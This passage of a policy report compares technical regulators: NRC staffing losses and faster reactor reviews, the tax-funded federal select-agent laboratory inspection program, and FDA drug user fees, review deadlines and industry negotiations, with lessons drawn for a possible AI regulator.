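A review requires expert staff before the company applies. In pre-application meetings, staff explain what an application must contain and judge how mature the design is and what information is missing. Nieh told the Senate committee that this helps the agency set priorities. The company can submit white papers and topical reports on single questions, and staff can audit its work or check whether a draft application is ready. If the design is unfamiliar, reviewers also use these months to learn the technology. Once the application arrives, staff check that it is complete enough to review, though GAO notes that the NRC now plans to start parts of a review before formally accepting the application.

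Managers then put together a team. Reviewing a fuel factory, for example, might require a nuclear engineer, an inspector who knows such plants, and a specialist in preventing accidental chain reactions. The dedicated teams GAO described were meant to keep the same people throughout a review, since a replacement has to learn the design and may reopen questions that a colleague had settled.

The NRC used to rely heavily on personal knowledge to find staff with the right expertise. Until 2025, it had no complete inventory of who was qualified in which specialty, because each office ran its own training program and kept its own records. It has since put more than 80 qualification programs into one catalog and is building staff profiles that managers can search. It also moves people between offices. Staff from other regions and headquarters carried out about half of the inspections for the restart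 of the Palisades plant in Michigan.

The NRC can hire contractors, including the Department of Energy's national laboratories, when its own staff lack a skill. Sandia National Laboratories, for example, develops a computer program that the NRC uses to model severe accidents. Contracting gives the agency access to specialists it could not employ full time. But the laboratories belong to a department that promotes nuclear power, and the NRC still needs someone in-house who can frame the question and recognize a poor answer.

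Training new reviewers takes longer. The agency's apprenticeship program is three months of classes followed by three five-month placements, and Commissioner Douglas Weaver told the senators that graduates are still not fully qualified. The first three classes, which started in 2020, 2022 and 2024, produced 71 graduates. The NRC now recruits a class every year and planned to take 30 apprentices in July 2026. At that rate, it would need about 17 years to train as many people as it lost in 16 months.

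Experienced hires can qualify faster. In a pilot for resident inspectors, who work full time at a power plant, the NRC based training on the tasks of the job and what each person could already do. Average time to basic qualification fell by 24%, or about 1.7 months. Staff can also skip some courses by passing an exam. For example, a two-hour test can replace a 72-hour class on power plant engineering. They still have to pass an oral board or practical exercise. Training is harder to shorten in some specialties. For example, learning to inspect the condition of welds and other aging parts often takes years.

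The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gives a second opinion on the staff's work near the end of a major review. It can catch a weak argument, but it can't redo a whole team's work.

AI tools now speed up part of the licensing process. Graham (2026) reported in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* that Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, said the agency was still testing how much automated tools could improve its work. If software takes over much of the searching and drafting, a smaller staff can handle more applications. But a reviewer who knows the technology still has to decide whether the conclusion is right, and many of the people best able to do that have left.

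### Two explanations for faster reviews

The NRC's reviews have become faster. It finished reviewing TerraPower's construction permit application in under 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. It renewed the license of the H.B. Robinson plant in South Carolina in under 12 months, about half of what was normal two years earlier.

Agency leaders attribute this to better choices about what to examine. Wright said in 2025 that he wanted a "leaner, more mission-focused agency" and that nobody was asking the staff to compromise safety. His successor, Nieh, told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works that the NRC wants to "do less with less" because some of its past work did little for safety. He described reviewers who spent time on a ventilation system with no safety role until managers told them to stop. He said changes under the ADVANCE Act saved about $6 million and 30 full-time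 posts in licensing, and $9 million and 40 posts in oversight. The NRC requested nearly $80 million less for fiscal 2027 than it received for 2026.

The NRC has formalized how it allocates review time. Since October 2025, managers have set target hours for many routine requests from operating reactors and directed staff toward the riskiest parts, according to the agency's January to March report. Reviewers also rely more on precedent, so they don't have to settle the same question again for each plant.

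This explanation is convincing for familiar work such as license renewals, which the staff have done many times for reactors that have run for decades. TerraPower's chief executive, whom Whitehouse quoted, said progress at the NRC began four or more years ago and that the agency "is no longer the big concern". That progress began before the departures, and so did the TerraPower review, which started in 2024, when most of the people who have since left were still there. The early results are therefore weak evidence of what the smaller staff can do.

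Crowell told the Senate committee that the NRC has met its ambitious schedules while reviewing new designs more or less one at a time, and that it will struggle more when several applications for different technologies arrive together. He also worried that it might not have the right skills to review them. Commissioner Matthew Marzano, a former reactor operator, warned that schedule pressure could start to drive outcomes and that people make more mistakes when they rush through complicated, connected tasks. At the NRC's briefing, he had called the decline in staff "untenable".

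In Nieh's ventilation example, managers could drop the question because someone had the expertise to see that the system had no effect on the safety case. Reviewers of a first-of-its-kind reactor have less experience to draw on when deciding which details are safe to ignore. Nieh acknowledged that the agency might still have to add people in narrow fields such as fuel or electrical controls.

The clearest reductions in scrutiny are at operating plants rather than in licensing. Senator Edward Markey said changes to the oversight program would cut inspection hours by nearly half. The NRC also plans to let plant owners design and run the mock attacks that test their own security, which Markey compared to students grading their own exams. Marzano thought this change might conflict with a law requiring the commission to conduct the exercises, but he thought the conflict of interest could perhaps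 be managed. The NRC missed some planned inspections in 2025, which it attributed to the shutdown.

Nobody at the hearing named a hazard that a fast review had missed. That is only mildly reassuring, because a mistake in the review of an unbuilt reactor could stay hidden for years. Someone outside the licensing offices would need to check a sample of completed reviews for what the staff left out. The inspector general could do some of this, but the 2027 proposal would cut that office's budget by about 24%.

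### Political pressure on a fee-funded agency

Licensees reimburse most of the NRC's budget, but the agency was still subject to the hiring freeze and the deferred resignation program. The president's control over personnel and procedure mattered more than the source of the agency's funding.

In June 2025, President Trump removed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a former chair. Commissioners serve fixed five-year terms, which are meant to make them harder to pressure. Whitehouse called the removal a firing without cause. Almost a year later, Crowell, a sitting commissioner, told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works that commissioners now had to think twice about what they said "for fear of being fired", and that this affected the staff as well. He was publicly saying that the removal had made him and his colleagues more cautious, though his testimony doesn't show that anyone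 changed a vote. Nieh, by contrast, saw enthusiasm among the staff and said they were not shy about disagreeing with him.

The White House gained other influence over the agency in 2025. A February order required independent agencies to send significant rules to the president's budget office for review before publication. Executive Order 14300, the source of the fee caps, also directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and reorganize. The reorganization took effect on June 15, 2026, and grouped the staff around new reactors, operating reactors, and nuclear materials and waste. NRC managers said they had already been planning a similar reorganization under the ADVANCE Act.

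A three-member steering committee oversees the rewriting of the rules. Two members are senior NRC officials and the third is on loan to the agency. No commissioner attends its meetings. Whitehouse asked repeatedly who the committee reports to. Nieh replied that it only manages the project and that commissioners remain free to reject its recommendations, but he did not name anyone. The NRC has also stopped publishing commissioners' votes on proposed rules, which makes it harder for outsiders to see whether commissioners reject the committee's recommendations. Nieh said the budget office's comments had so far changed little of the technical substance.

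The NRC may also face pressure from designs that other departments have already cleared. By May 2026, the Department of Energy had approved three reactors to begin operating under a pilot program and aimed to start them by July 4. It advertised the program as a fast track to an NRC commercial license. In April, the NRC had published a draft rule that would let applicants use data from reactors authorized by the energy or defense departments. Nieh explained that if the Department of Energy had already tested a fuel, the NRC would examine the results rather than repeat the experiments.

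Reusing good test data is sensible, and the NRC also plans to reuse what French regulators learned from a uranium enrichment plant. But a staff short of time may accept another department's conclusion along with its measurements. Nieh promised no "rubber stamping", and all five commissioners told the Senate committee that they would reopen any issue they thought the first review had not investigated properly. The NRC was also exploring whether a reactor authorized by the Department of Energy could move straight to a commercial license and keep running. Its reviewers would then be judging a reactor that was already built and operating, with another part of the government committed to its success.

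Whitehouse blamed "unqualified developers seeking shortcuts" for encouraging the Department of Energy to take over the NRC's role. If he is right, this would be regulatory capture that bypassed the agency's fees. But Carpenter and Moss would also ask for evidence that those developers helped cause the policy change, and the president had his own reasons for wanting more reactors quickly.

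## The small staffs that inspect select-agent laboratories

A laboratory in the United States needs federal permission to hold select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that the government lists as potentially severe threats to people, animals or plants. Examples include the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. Two small government staffs register and inspect these laboratories. Taxpayers fund both staffs, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bills its licensees for most of its budget, so the comparison can show which problems a technical regulator still has when no licensee pays for it.

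In 1996, after someone obtained plague bacteria by mail order, Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to regulate transfers of dangerous pathogens. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, it extended the rules to anyone who possesses or uses a select agent and gave the Department of Agriculture (USDA) matching powers over threats to animals and crops.

### How CDC and USDA divide the work

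HHS delegated its part to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which regulates agents dangerous to people, such as Ebola. USDA delegated its part to the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), which regulates agents dangerous to animals or plants, such as the foot-and-mouth virus. Both agencies regulate agents that threaten people and animals alike, such as anthrax bacteria, and a laboratory that works with one of these may register with either agency.

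Together the two offices run the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates 63 agents and toxins. CDC handles 84% of the registrations. A registered "entity" may be a single laboratory or several. According to CDC's *About Regulatory Science and Compliance*, the CDC office also runs the permit system for importing infectious material and oversees the containment of poliovirus.

### From application to correction

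A university that wants to study anthrax bacteria must apply to CDC or APHIS and name a "responsible official", the employee who must make sure the laboratory follows the rules. It also has to write security and safety plans, train its staff and keep records. The FBI checks everyone who will have access to the bacteria. In 2024, 8,902 people had an active clearance of this kind, and the Federal Select Agent Program denied access to 18.

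Inspectors visit a laboratory before the program issues a certificate, which lasts at most three years. They return before each renewal and at least once in between, and since 2017 these interim visits have been unannounced. GAO's 2017 audit of the program, *High-Containment Laboratories*, describes inspections ranging from one day with one or two inspectors to a couple of weeks with as many as ten. The inspectors work through checklists, read training and inventory records, look over the workspace and interview staff.

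Back at the office, the inspectors decide how serious each violation is, consulting managers and lawyers where necessary, and write a report. The program aims to send the university the report within 30 business days, and to notify it of any immediate threat within ten. The university then has to correct the problems. For serious or repeated violations, the program can offer a voluntary corrective action plan, but it may suspend or revoke the registration of a laboratory that declines. Inspectors may also make extra visits to a laboratory with repeated violations, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*. The program can refer a case to investigators who can fine a laboratory up to $500,000 per violation, or to the FBI if it suspects a crime.

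If the university later wants to add a room or another pathogen, it must first get its registration amended. Laboratories told GAO that simple changes took weeks or months and major ones a year or more. One laboratory lost a grant because it waited more than a year for approval.

The Federal Select Agent Program rarely uses its strongest penalties. In 2024, it did not suspend or revoke any registrations, and only two entities were on corrective action plans. Laboratories filed 273 reports of releases, none of which caused illness or spread outside a laboratory. A release can be as minor as a vial spilled inside a safety cabinet. The program concludes that laboratories generally comply. That may well be right, but the enforcement figures would look much the same if inspectors were missing violations or reluctant to punish them.

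### Who pays for the inspections

CDC once charged laboratories a fee, which its *Site Registration Fee Schedule and Related Matters* (1997) set at $13,000 to $15,000 for three years, depending on the size of the facility, plus $2,000 for laboratories at the highest containment level. CDC calculated the fee by dividing the expected cost of labor, travel and overhead among an estimated 200 facilities. The basic fees would have raised about $2.8 million over three years. A contractor was to do most of the inspecting, and CDC's estimate allowed for 1,000 hours a year from the contractor's laboratory inspector, about half of a full-time job.

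The fee lasted 19 months. Many laboratories objected that it was too high, especially for small facilities with fixed budgets. CDC's *Suspension of Site Registration Fee for Facilities Transferring or Receiving Select Agents* (1998) announced that the agency had enough money in its own budget to cover the cost and would contact laboratories about refunds. The agency planned to reconsider the fee every year. HHS's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2005) replaced the whole section of the regulations that had provided for the fee.

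Laboratories now appear to pay nothing for registration or inspection. CDC's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriation Committees* for fiscal 2027 shows the program's money coming from a $139 million preparedness appropriation that also covers the agency's emergency operations center, import permits and poliovirus work. The main user fees USDA lists for APHIS are for imports and exports, plant health certificates and veterinary tests, with only about $4,000 a year under "other".

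CDC doesn't say how much of the $139 million goes to select agents. In fiscal 2016, its part of the program had a budget of about $21 million and APHIS's part had about $5.5 million, according to GAO. If the 276 laboratories then registered had split the combined cost equally, each would have owed about $96,000 a year, far more than the old fee.

Charging laboratories would save taxpayers less than charging reactor owners does, because much of the fee would come out of other public budgets or research grants. Of the entities registered in 2024, 42% belonged to federal, state or other governments, 36% were academic and only 17% were commercial.

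The program charges no fees, so it loses no income when a laboratory gives up its registration. In 2024 it removed five biological agents from the list. CDC said the change would significantly reduce the burden on some laboratories and let inspectors concentrate on more dangerous agents. A regulator funded by registration fees would have had a financial reason to keep the five agents on the list.

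### Inspectors and their workload

GAO audited the program from July 2016 to October 2017. It assessed the program against five elements of effective oversight: independence, the ability to perform reviews, expertise, transparency and the power to enforce. GAO had earlier used the same elements for nuclear safety and for oil and gas. The auditors read program records, held a two-day meeting of 18 experts with the National Academy of Sciences, and interviewed officials, inspectors and people at 18 registered laboratories. They did not treat the laboratories' views as representative. The program fell short on every element. GAO made 11 recommendations, which amount to six changes because it addressed most of them to both agencies. It has since closed all 11 as implemented.

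Staffing was one of the weaknesses. In August 2017, CDC had 51 inspector posts, seven of them vacant, and APHIS had 11, up from seven in 2015. Comparing those numbers with the inspections of 2024 gives a rough idea of the workload, although staffing may have changed in between:

| | CDC | APHIS |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector posts filled, August 2017 | 44 | 11 |
| Inspections done alone, 2024 | 119 | 24 |
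| Joint inspections, 2024 | 53 | 53 |
| Inspections per inspector, counting joint ones for both | 3.9 | 7.0 |

The program as a whole had 196 inspections and 55 inspectors, or about 3.6 inspections per inspector. But inspectors usually travel in teams, and if the average team had four people, each inspector would make about 14 trips a year. GAO found that inspectors often spent 30% to 50% of their time traveling, and that APHIS inspectors generally spent 50% to 75%. Between trips, they write reports, process amendments and answer laboratories' questions.

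The staff seem able to keep up with routine inspections. The 230 entities registered in 2024 would need about 153 inspections a year if each were inspected twice every three years, once for renewal and once in between, and the program did 196. The officials GAO interviewed were more worried about emergencies. In 2015, the program had to investigate a Defense Department laboratory that had sent live anthrax bacteria to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years. Even after the new hiring, officials doubted that they could handle another incident of that size and still complete the year's inspections.

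APHIS had lacked enough money for its part of the program for years, according to its own 2016 review. Until it hired a facilities specialist in August 2017, a security specialist inspected the ventilation systems that keep pathogens from escaping. It paid for new posts from a contingency fund. The inspectors were tax-funded but still short of staff, because they had to compete for money with their parent agency's other work.

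### Skill and training

Most of the inspectors are highly educated. Many at CDC have doctorates in microbiology or a related field, and many at APHIS have doctorates in veterinary medicine. Most of the laboratories GAO interviewed thought the inspectors knew enough to do the job.

Inspectors who know microbiology may still apply the same rule differently. CDC reviewed its part of the program in 2015, and CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins* records that some laboratories had noticed differences in inspectors' skills and approach. The laboratories had an interest in complaining, but GAO reported that the agencies' internal reviews had also found that inspectors' knowledge of the regulations was uneven. Some inspectors had treated good practice as a legal requirement. CDC ordered more specific checklists and better training for the parts of an inspection that depend on judgment.

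Inspectors also had trouble keeping up with the science. They told GAO that they needed more training in new laboratory techniques and equipment, but they rarely got to outside conferences because they already traveled too much and had to compete for training money with CDC and APHIS scientists. Those scientists got priority if they were presenting research, and inspectors seldom had any to present. The same could happen at any regulator that hires scientists and gives them only compliance work, since their expertise will slowly go out of date.

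GAO recommended a joint workforce plan, because each agency had been planning for its own needs. The agencies assessed their staffing and training together, and by September 2020 they had developed 12 joint courses for new inspectors and six for experienced ones. They also began using a new computer system to move staff where they were needed.

### Late reports and the 2025 shutdown

Inspection reports now arrive much faster. CDC missed the 30-day target for 36% of reports in 2015 and 27% in 2016, with the slowest taking 224 business days. GAO cited workload as one of the main reasons for the delays. From 2022 to 2024, both agencies sent every report on time.

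In 2025, the share of reports on time fell to 88%, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. Of the 20 late reports, 19 were late because Congress had not passed appropriations for the two departments, which limited the program's work from October 1 to November 12. The other missed its deadline by a day.

The lapse may also have reduced the number of inspections. The program issued 157 reports on 2025 inspections and had 12 more pending at the end of December, which suggests about 169 inspections, down from 196 the year before. Losing 43 days of the year would be expected to cause a drop of about that size. Fees alone would not have prevented this, since the NRC also missed inspections during the shutdown.

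It is harder to tell whether the program has lost inspectors. CDC's preparedness account paid for 478 full-time-equivalent staff in fiscal 2025 and 464 in 2026, and CDC's 2027 request would cut that to 396. But the account covers much more than select agents, and most of the proposed savings come from grants to state and local health departments. The $139 million that includes funding for the inspectors would stay the same. USDA expected APHIS to have about a fifth fewer permanent posts in 2026 in grades GS-13 to GS-15, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. That figure covers the whole agency, so the inspectors may have been affected more or less than other staff.

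### Counting vials

Many of the experts and laboratory representatives who spoke to GAO thought inspectors spent too much time on inventories. Inspectors counted vials, examined them and compared them with the records. A thief could take a little of a sample and grow more elsewhere, leaving the count unchanged. Some laboratories also complained about records checks meant to confirm that "Rob" in one document was "Robert" in another.

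The serious incidents of 2014 and 2015 were accidents. Some experts thought the select-agent program had paid too little attention to whether laboratories' safety procedures worked, and that this may have contributed to the accidents. Program officials replied that laboratories were responsible for checking their own procedures, and noted that nobody had reported a theft since reporting became compulsory in 2003. The lack of reported thefts is weak evidence either way, because inventory checks may deter thieves, but a theft that the checks can't detect would not appear in the record.

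The emphasis on security came from the program's origins, so better-qualified inspectors would not have corrected it. Congress created the program in response to terrorism, and senior APHIS officials feared losing sight of that purpose. They also told GAO that security is much easier to inspect than safety. An inspector can see whether a door has a lock, but can't easily tell from a short visit whether people handle pathogens safely every day. Regulators in Great Britain and Canada began with laboratory safety and don't count vials at every inspection. British inspectors examine a sample of a laboratory's safety measures, and they choose which laboratories to visit based partly on which pathogens each one holds and how it uses them.

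GAO asked the program to identify the riskiest laboratory activities and concentrate on them. By September 2020, the program was scoring each entity by its size, the agents it held and its past violations, and using the scores to schedule inspections. GAO accepted this, although it had asked for more. The scores help managers decide where to send inspectors, but are less useful for deciding what to examine there.

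### Regulators that run laboratories

CDC and APHIS both own laboratories that the program regulates. In 2014, CDC shipped a specimen contaminated with H5N1 flu and may have exposed people to anthrax. A regulator inside CDC then had to oversee the agency's response to these accidents.

The agencies have tried to separate running laboratories from inspecting them. In 2003, CDC moved its select-agent staff to an office that had no registered laboratories. In 2012, the agencies agreed that APHIS, part of USDA, would lead inspections of CDC's laboratories, and in 2015 they added that CDC would lead inspections of USDA's. APHIS still led at least three inspections of USDA laboratories after the 2015 change, which officials told GAO they had overlooked.

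The exchange also requires each agency to have enough experts of its own. CDC inspectors still helped inspect CDC's laboratories because they knew more about human pathogens than APHIS inspectors did. Some APHIS inspectors said they depended on CDC colleagues to fill gaps in their knowledge. This shortage of expertise weakened the program's independence as well as its inspections.

There is some evidence that government laboratories got gentler treatment. From 2003 to 2016, the program suspended or revoked ten registrations, only one of them federal. That alone means little, because federal laboratories made up just 13% of the register in 2024. More worryingly, the program referred several laboratories to HHS investigators for failing to kill pathogens properly, but did not refer HHS's own laboratories for two such incidents in 2014. Neither department had ever fined a federal laboratory.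 The HHS inspector general's office reasoned that such a fine would only move money around within the government, and that corrective action plans work better. The first point is fair, but it means that fines, which can be used against private laboratories, are not a real threat to federal ones.

After GAO's audit, the agencies wrote a joint procedure for assigning inspections and began checking the assignments before and after each inspection. Under the procedure, CDC leads inspections of laboratories that APHIS owns, which is narrower than the 2015 promise to cover all USDA laboratories. The program also commissioned an outside review, which was finished in 2019. It acted on some of the review's eight recommendations, including a change to APHIS's reporting lines, but both offices still belong to agencies that own laboratories.

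Officials see advantages in housing the inspectors within CDC and APHIS. Inspectors can ask CDC scientists about an unfamiliar technique, and the parent agency can lend money and staff in an emergency. Great Britain instead gets scientific advice from outside committees, and its inspectors work for a separate health and safety agency that owns none of the laboratories they visit. British officials told GAO that this independence also gives the agency control over its own budget and staffing. Tax funding has kept American laboratories from using fees as leverage over their inspectors, but CDC and APHIS still control the inspectors' staffing and run some of the laboratories those inspectors visit.

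## Drug companies' fees and the Food and Drug Administration

The inspectors of select-agent laboratories rely on what their parent agencies can spare. Drug reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also depended entirely on taxes until 1992, and by then they had a backlog of overdue applications. Drug companies and patient groups wanted faster decisions. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year, companies would pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA would commit to deciding on applications by set dates.

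Congress passes the act for five years at a time and has renewed it six times, most recently in 2022. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate what the agency will do in return for the fees. The FDA sets out the agreed terms in a "commitment letter", which covers review deadlines, meetings with companies and hiring.

### What the companies pay

A company pays an application fee when it submits a new drug for review. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the fee is $4,600,753 if approval requires clinical data and half that if it doesn't, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page. The company also pays a yearly program fee of $416,857 for each approved product on the market. Each strength of a drug counts as a product, up to five per application.

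The NRC bills applicants for the hours its staff spend on them, but the FDA pools its fees and spends them on drug review as a whole. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 explains how the agency sets the fees. The agency starts with the previous year's revenue target and adjusts it for inflation, workload, promised hiring and the size of its reserve. It then sets program fees to raise 80% of the new total and application fees to raise the other 20%.

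Because the FDA sets its fees to raise a fixed total, it gains little revenue by approving one more drug. The new product will owe program fees, but they mostly reduce what other companies pay the next year. The agency also keeps the application fee if it reviews a drug and rejects it.

The FDA's drug fee income is steady because most of it comes from program fees. In 2024, application fees came in 25% below forecast, but program fees exceeded their forecast, and total collections fell short by only 0.12%. In 2025, companies owed nothing on about 43% of applications, mostly because the drug was for a rare disease or came from a small company applying for the first time. Program fees that year came from 2,781 products, each supplying about 0.03% of the FDA's drug fee income. Large companies own many products, but the FDA still depends far less on any one company than a regulator funded by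 a handful of AI developers would.

### The minimum Congress must contribute

The FDA spent $1.76 billion on drug review in fiscal 2025, and fees covered 77% of it. Taxpayers covered the other $399 million. The FDA can use the fees only while tax funding stays above two minimums, a safeguard based on 1997 levels and adjusted for inflation. In 2025, the minimums were well below what Congress provided:

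| Tax money | Minimum | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| For all FDA salaries and expenses | $1,594 million | $3,522 million |
| Spent on drug review | $288 million | $399 million |

Congress could therefore have cut the tax money for drug review by 28%, or the FDA's whole tax-funded budget by more than half, before the fees stopped. The minimums rise only with inflation, so fees can pay for nearly all the growth in spending. Between 2021 and 2025, the FDA's yearly spending on drug review rose by about $250 million in fee money and $9 million in tax money. A medical review article, *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, argues that fee income gives Congress less reason to fund the agency, and these figures fit that argument. An AI agency with a similar safeguard would need a minimum that rises with its workload, or taxpayers' share of its funding would shrink in the same way.

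### More reviewers and faster reviews

The FDA spends most of its drug fees on payroll, including $972 million in 2025. That year, fees and taxes supported 5,153 staff-years of drug review, up from 4,461 in 2021. The 2022 renewal of the fee program included a commitment to add 352 posts over five years. The FDA spent $292 million in fees in the program's first five years and $5.4 billion from 2018 to 2022, without adjusting for inflation.

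The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The medical review article gives a median of 29 months in 1987 and 17 months within two years of the act. It also reports that only 2% to 3% of new drugs in the 1980s reached the United States before any other country, compared with 60% in 1998.

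Fees were probably not the only reason for the improvement. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, found that more than half of new products used at least one special designation or expedited pathway, several of which came from other laws. But the FDA could hardly have cleared its backlog without more reviewers, and the largest improvement came soon after the fees began.

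The share of reviewed drugs that the FDA eventually approved also rose, from 60% in the early 1990s to 80% by 2000. Companies may have submitted better applications once they could get more advice from the agency, or the FDA may have become more lenient. The approval rate alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The deadlines commit the FDA to a decision, which can be a refusal. For most review goals, the target is to act on time in 90% of cases. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 records that the agency met all ten review goals for submissions received in 2024. Of the applications filed that year, it approved 76% of those with priority status and 68% of the others in the first round of review. An agency that turns down about a quarter to a third of applications the first time is not simply selling approvals, though many of the rejected applicants will correct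 the problems and succeed later.

### Approvals just before a deadline

Officials see a missed deadline immediately but may not discover a mistaken approval for years. No law punishes the FDA for deciding late, but the agency has to negotiate its next five years of fees with the companies it kept waiting. Reviewers who are short of time therefore have a reason to finish by the deadline even if they are unsure their decision is right.

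In a 2008 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They found that 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug label, versus 3% of the others.

The FDA objected that Carpenter's data contained errors. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but replied that the FDA's records had missed many too. He released his raw data and a 151-page memo. In the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

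Those percentages work out to about 13 drugs near a deadline and 11 others. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, but reclassifying a few of these two dozen drugs could noticeably change the result. More fundamentally, hard applications take longer to review, so the drugs approved near a deadline may have been riskier from the start.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) covered a longer period and more kinds of safety problem in a follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They found that decisions clustered just before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They used matching, which compares drugs that are similar in other ways, to estimate how much of the difference was due to timing. They linked the safety problems to tens of thousands of additional hospitalizations, adverse reactions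 and deaths.

Data from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that a deadline may cut short the work the FDA has to do near the end of a review, when it settles the drug's label and plans how to manage its risks. The FDA might then have been right to approve a drug but failed to warn doctors properly about its dangers. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledged that deadlines could still do more good than harm if they sped up decisions enough.

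The FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study challenged this one too. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the new analysis left out obvious confounding variables and used data with several clear errors. When they cleaned the data and added plausible variables, the link between time pressure and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. This seriously weakens the finding, but it doesn't show that deadlines are harmless, because severe safety problems are so rare that a real effect could go undetected.

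A more recent study avoids some of this dispute by comparing drugs by when they were approved. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021), using data from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, found that approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, even where no formal rule sets a deadline then. In a summary of the study, Cohen and colleagues put December's share at 18.64%, more than double the 8.3% that an even spread would give. Drugs approved before these informal deadlines had significantly more adverse effects, including deaths, and the pattern was strongest for the most rushed drugs.

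The time of year when a drug is approved is less closely tied to its difficulty than the length of its review is, so this result is harder to explain by risky drugs taking longer. This evidence isn't experimental either, and regulators may leave difficult cases until the end of the year. Together, the studies make it plausible that rushed approvals are less safe, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

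Delay also harms patients. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs under the user fee acts gave patients a benefit equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated the harm at no more than about 56,000 years of life lost, based on drugs that companies submitted under the first two acts and later withdrew for safety reasons.

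On these figures, the bargain was clearly worthwhile. The estimate of harm is deliberately high for withdrawn drugs, but it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with late or inadequate warnings, the kind of failure Carpenter and colleagues suspected. The calculation also doesn't separate the effect of the fees from that of the deadlines. The extra reviewers might have produced some of the benefit even if the FDA had been free to take longer over hard cases.

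### Whether money or deadlines cause the harm

The studies provide much more evidence about the FDA's deadlines than about its funding, though critics often describe the whole arrangement as industry funding. Carpenter and his co-authors compared drugs approved near a deadline with other drugs approved by the same fee-funded agency, so fees alone can't explain a difference between the two groups. If Congress paid for every reviewer with taxes but kept the deadlines, reviewers would still have a reason to rush.

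None of these studies compares fee-funded and tax-funded reviewers working to the same deadlines, which researchers would need to do to measure the effect of the money itself. There is reason to expect the direct effect on a single decision to be small, because the FDA pools its fees and no company can reduce a reviewer's salary by withholding payment. The money may even make reviews safer by paying for enough people to examine an application properly before the deadline.

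The industry has more leverage as a group because the FDA needs the fee program renewed every five years. This gives senior officials a reason to keep the companies satisfied with the program, even if no single applicant can threaten them.

The clearest remedy for rushed decisions is to allow more time when a review turns up a problem. The proposed terms for 2028 to 2032 would allow this in a limited way, by letting the FDA extend a deadline once, by three months, to resolve problems found during a factory inspection (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter*, 2026).

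### The industry's seat in the negotiations

The commitment letter determines how long reviewers have to examine the evidence on a drug, though not how much evidence is needed to show that the drug is safe. By helping to set that time, the companies that pay the fees help decide how thorough their own reviews can be.

The FDA and the industry held 127 negotiating sessions on those new terms, Orelli (2026) reported in *BIO 2026*. Patient and consumer groups had separate consultation meetings. At the sixth, in April, consumer groups raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data (FDA, 2026, minutes). The seventh, on May 20, lasted half an hour and served to confirm that the negotiations had already ended (FDA, 2026, minutes). The FDA also held public meetings and invited written comments, but the groups were mostly responding to terms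 that the FDA and the industry had worked out.

In at least one case, the industry appears to have obtained better terms. The FDA had proposed a $10 million penalty for companies that first tested a drug on people overseas. By April 2026, the penalty had been replaced with a fee cut of about $2 million for companies that ran those first tests in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The August proposal would halve the application fee if at least one early trial takes place in the country.

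This case comes closer than most complaints about fees to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture, because the industry wanted a change and seems to have caused it. But the change concerned where companies run trials, and it is far from clear whether the original penalty served the public better. The case doesn't show that the industry weakened the FDA's judgment of any drug.

The negotiations may have a subtler effect on the agency's priorities. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, an article calling for structural reform of the FDA, notes that successive fee laws have made relations between the agency and the industry more cooperative. The article describes the commitment letter as one way to change the agency's priorities. The proposed letter includes an outside assessment of how to reduce avoidable refusals, missed deadlines and extended reviews. These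 are reasonable to study, but they are mainly problems that applicants notice. The letter also addresses safety by supporting Sentinel, the FDA's system for monitoring drugs after approval.

An agency could collect fees and set deadlines without negotiating them with the companies. The legislature could set the fee formula, and the agency could propose its deadlines in a public rulemaking, where patients and companies would comment on the same draft. The industry would still have more staff and money than patients to put into its comments, but it would no longer negotiate separately with the agency.

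The current program expires at the end of September 2027. The FDA published the proposed letter in August 2026 and took comments until October 16. Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) explains that the agency has to send its recommendations to Congress by January 15, 2027. Congress must then pass a new law for the FDA to keep collecting the fees.

If Congress is late in renewing the fees, the FDA will have to rely on its reserve, which held about eleven and a half weeks of funding at the end of fiscal 2025. In earlier rounds, officials prepared layoff notices for thousands of drug reviewers as the expiry date approached, according to the biotechnology trade group BIO (2026). Companies have a strong interest in renewal too, since they can't sell new drugs without reviewers. But because the funding is renewed only every five years, reviewers periodically have to wonder whether they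 will keep their jobs, and experienced staff may leave before Congress decides.

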